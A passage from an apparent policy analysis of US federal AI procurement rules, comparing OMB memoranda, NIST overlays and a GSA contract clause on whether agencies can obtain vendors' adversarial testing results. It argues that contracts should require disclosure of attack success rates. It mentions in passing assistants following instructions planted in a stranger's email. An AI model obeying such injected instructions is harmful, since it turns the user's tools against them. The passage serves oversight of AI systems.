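None of the three routes now gives an authorizing official a clear right to the results of a vendor's own adversarial tests.

| Instrument | Who must act, and by when | Adversarial testing required? | Can it get the vendor's results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Agencies, by April 2026, for high-impact uses | No, only realistic testing | Only if the vendor agrees |
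| M-25-22 | Agencies, in solicitations since autumn 2025 | No | Yes, if the agency writes it into the contract |
| M-26-04 | Agencies, from March 2026 | No | Partly, through the vendor's model or system card |
| NIST's overlays | Nobody yet; final versions planned for 2027 | Undecided for assistants | Only if FedRAMP or an agency adopts them |
| GSA's clause | Vendors with the clause in their contract, since October 2026 | No, but the government may test | Partly, when a change has made the model worse |

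GSA's clause also lets the government ask for a vendor's documentation and testing methods, but Will reports that this part is tied to the "unbiased AI principles". A contracting officer can therefore ask how a vendor tested for political bias, but has a much weaker basis for asking how often the assistant followed instructions in a stranger's email.

The contract is still the most promising place to fix this. OMB's memoranda bind agencies, not vendors, so an agency that wants something from a vendor has to put it in a contract. A contract can name the exact product, tools and settings, and a vendor that breaks its terms can lose the sale. GSA has to take the clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, and could use that process to extend the documentation duty to attack success rates without requiring vendors to disclose the attacks themselves.

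Certification would spread the results further, because agencies that don't buy through GSA would also see a rate in a FedRAMP package. But that depends on an overlay that NIST hasn't drafted or an indicator that FedRAMP hasn't proposed. A contracting officer at the benefits agency could ask for the same rate in the next contract, as long as they do so before the agency's staff depend on the product.
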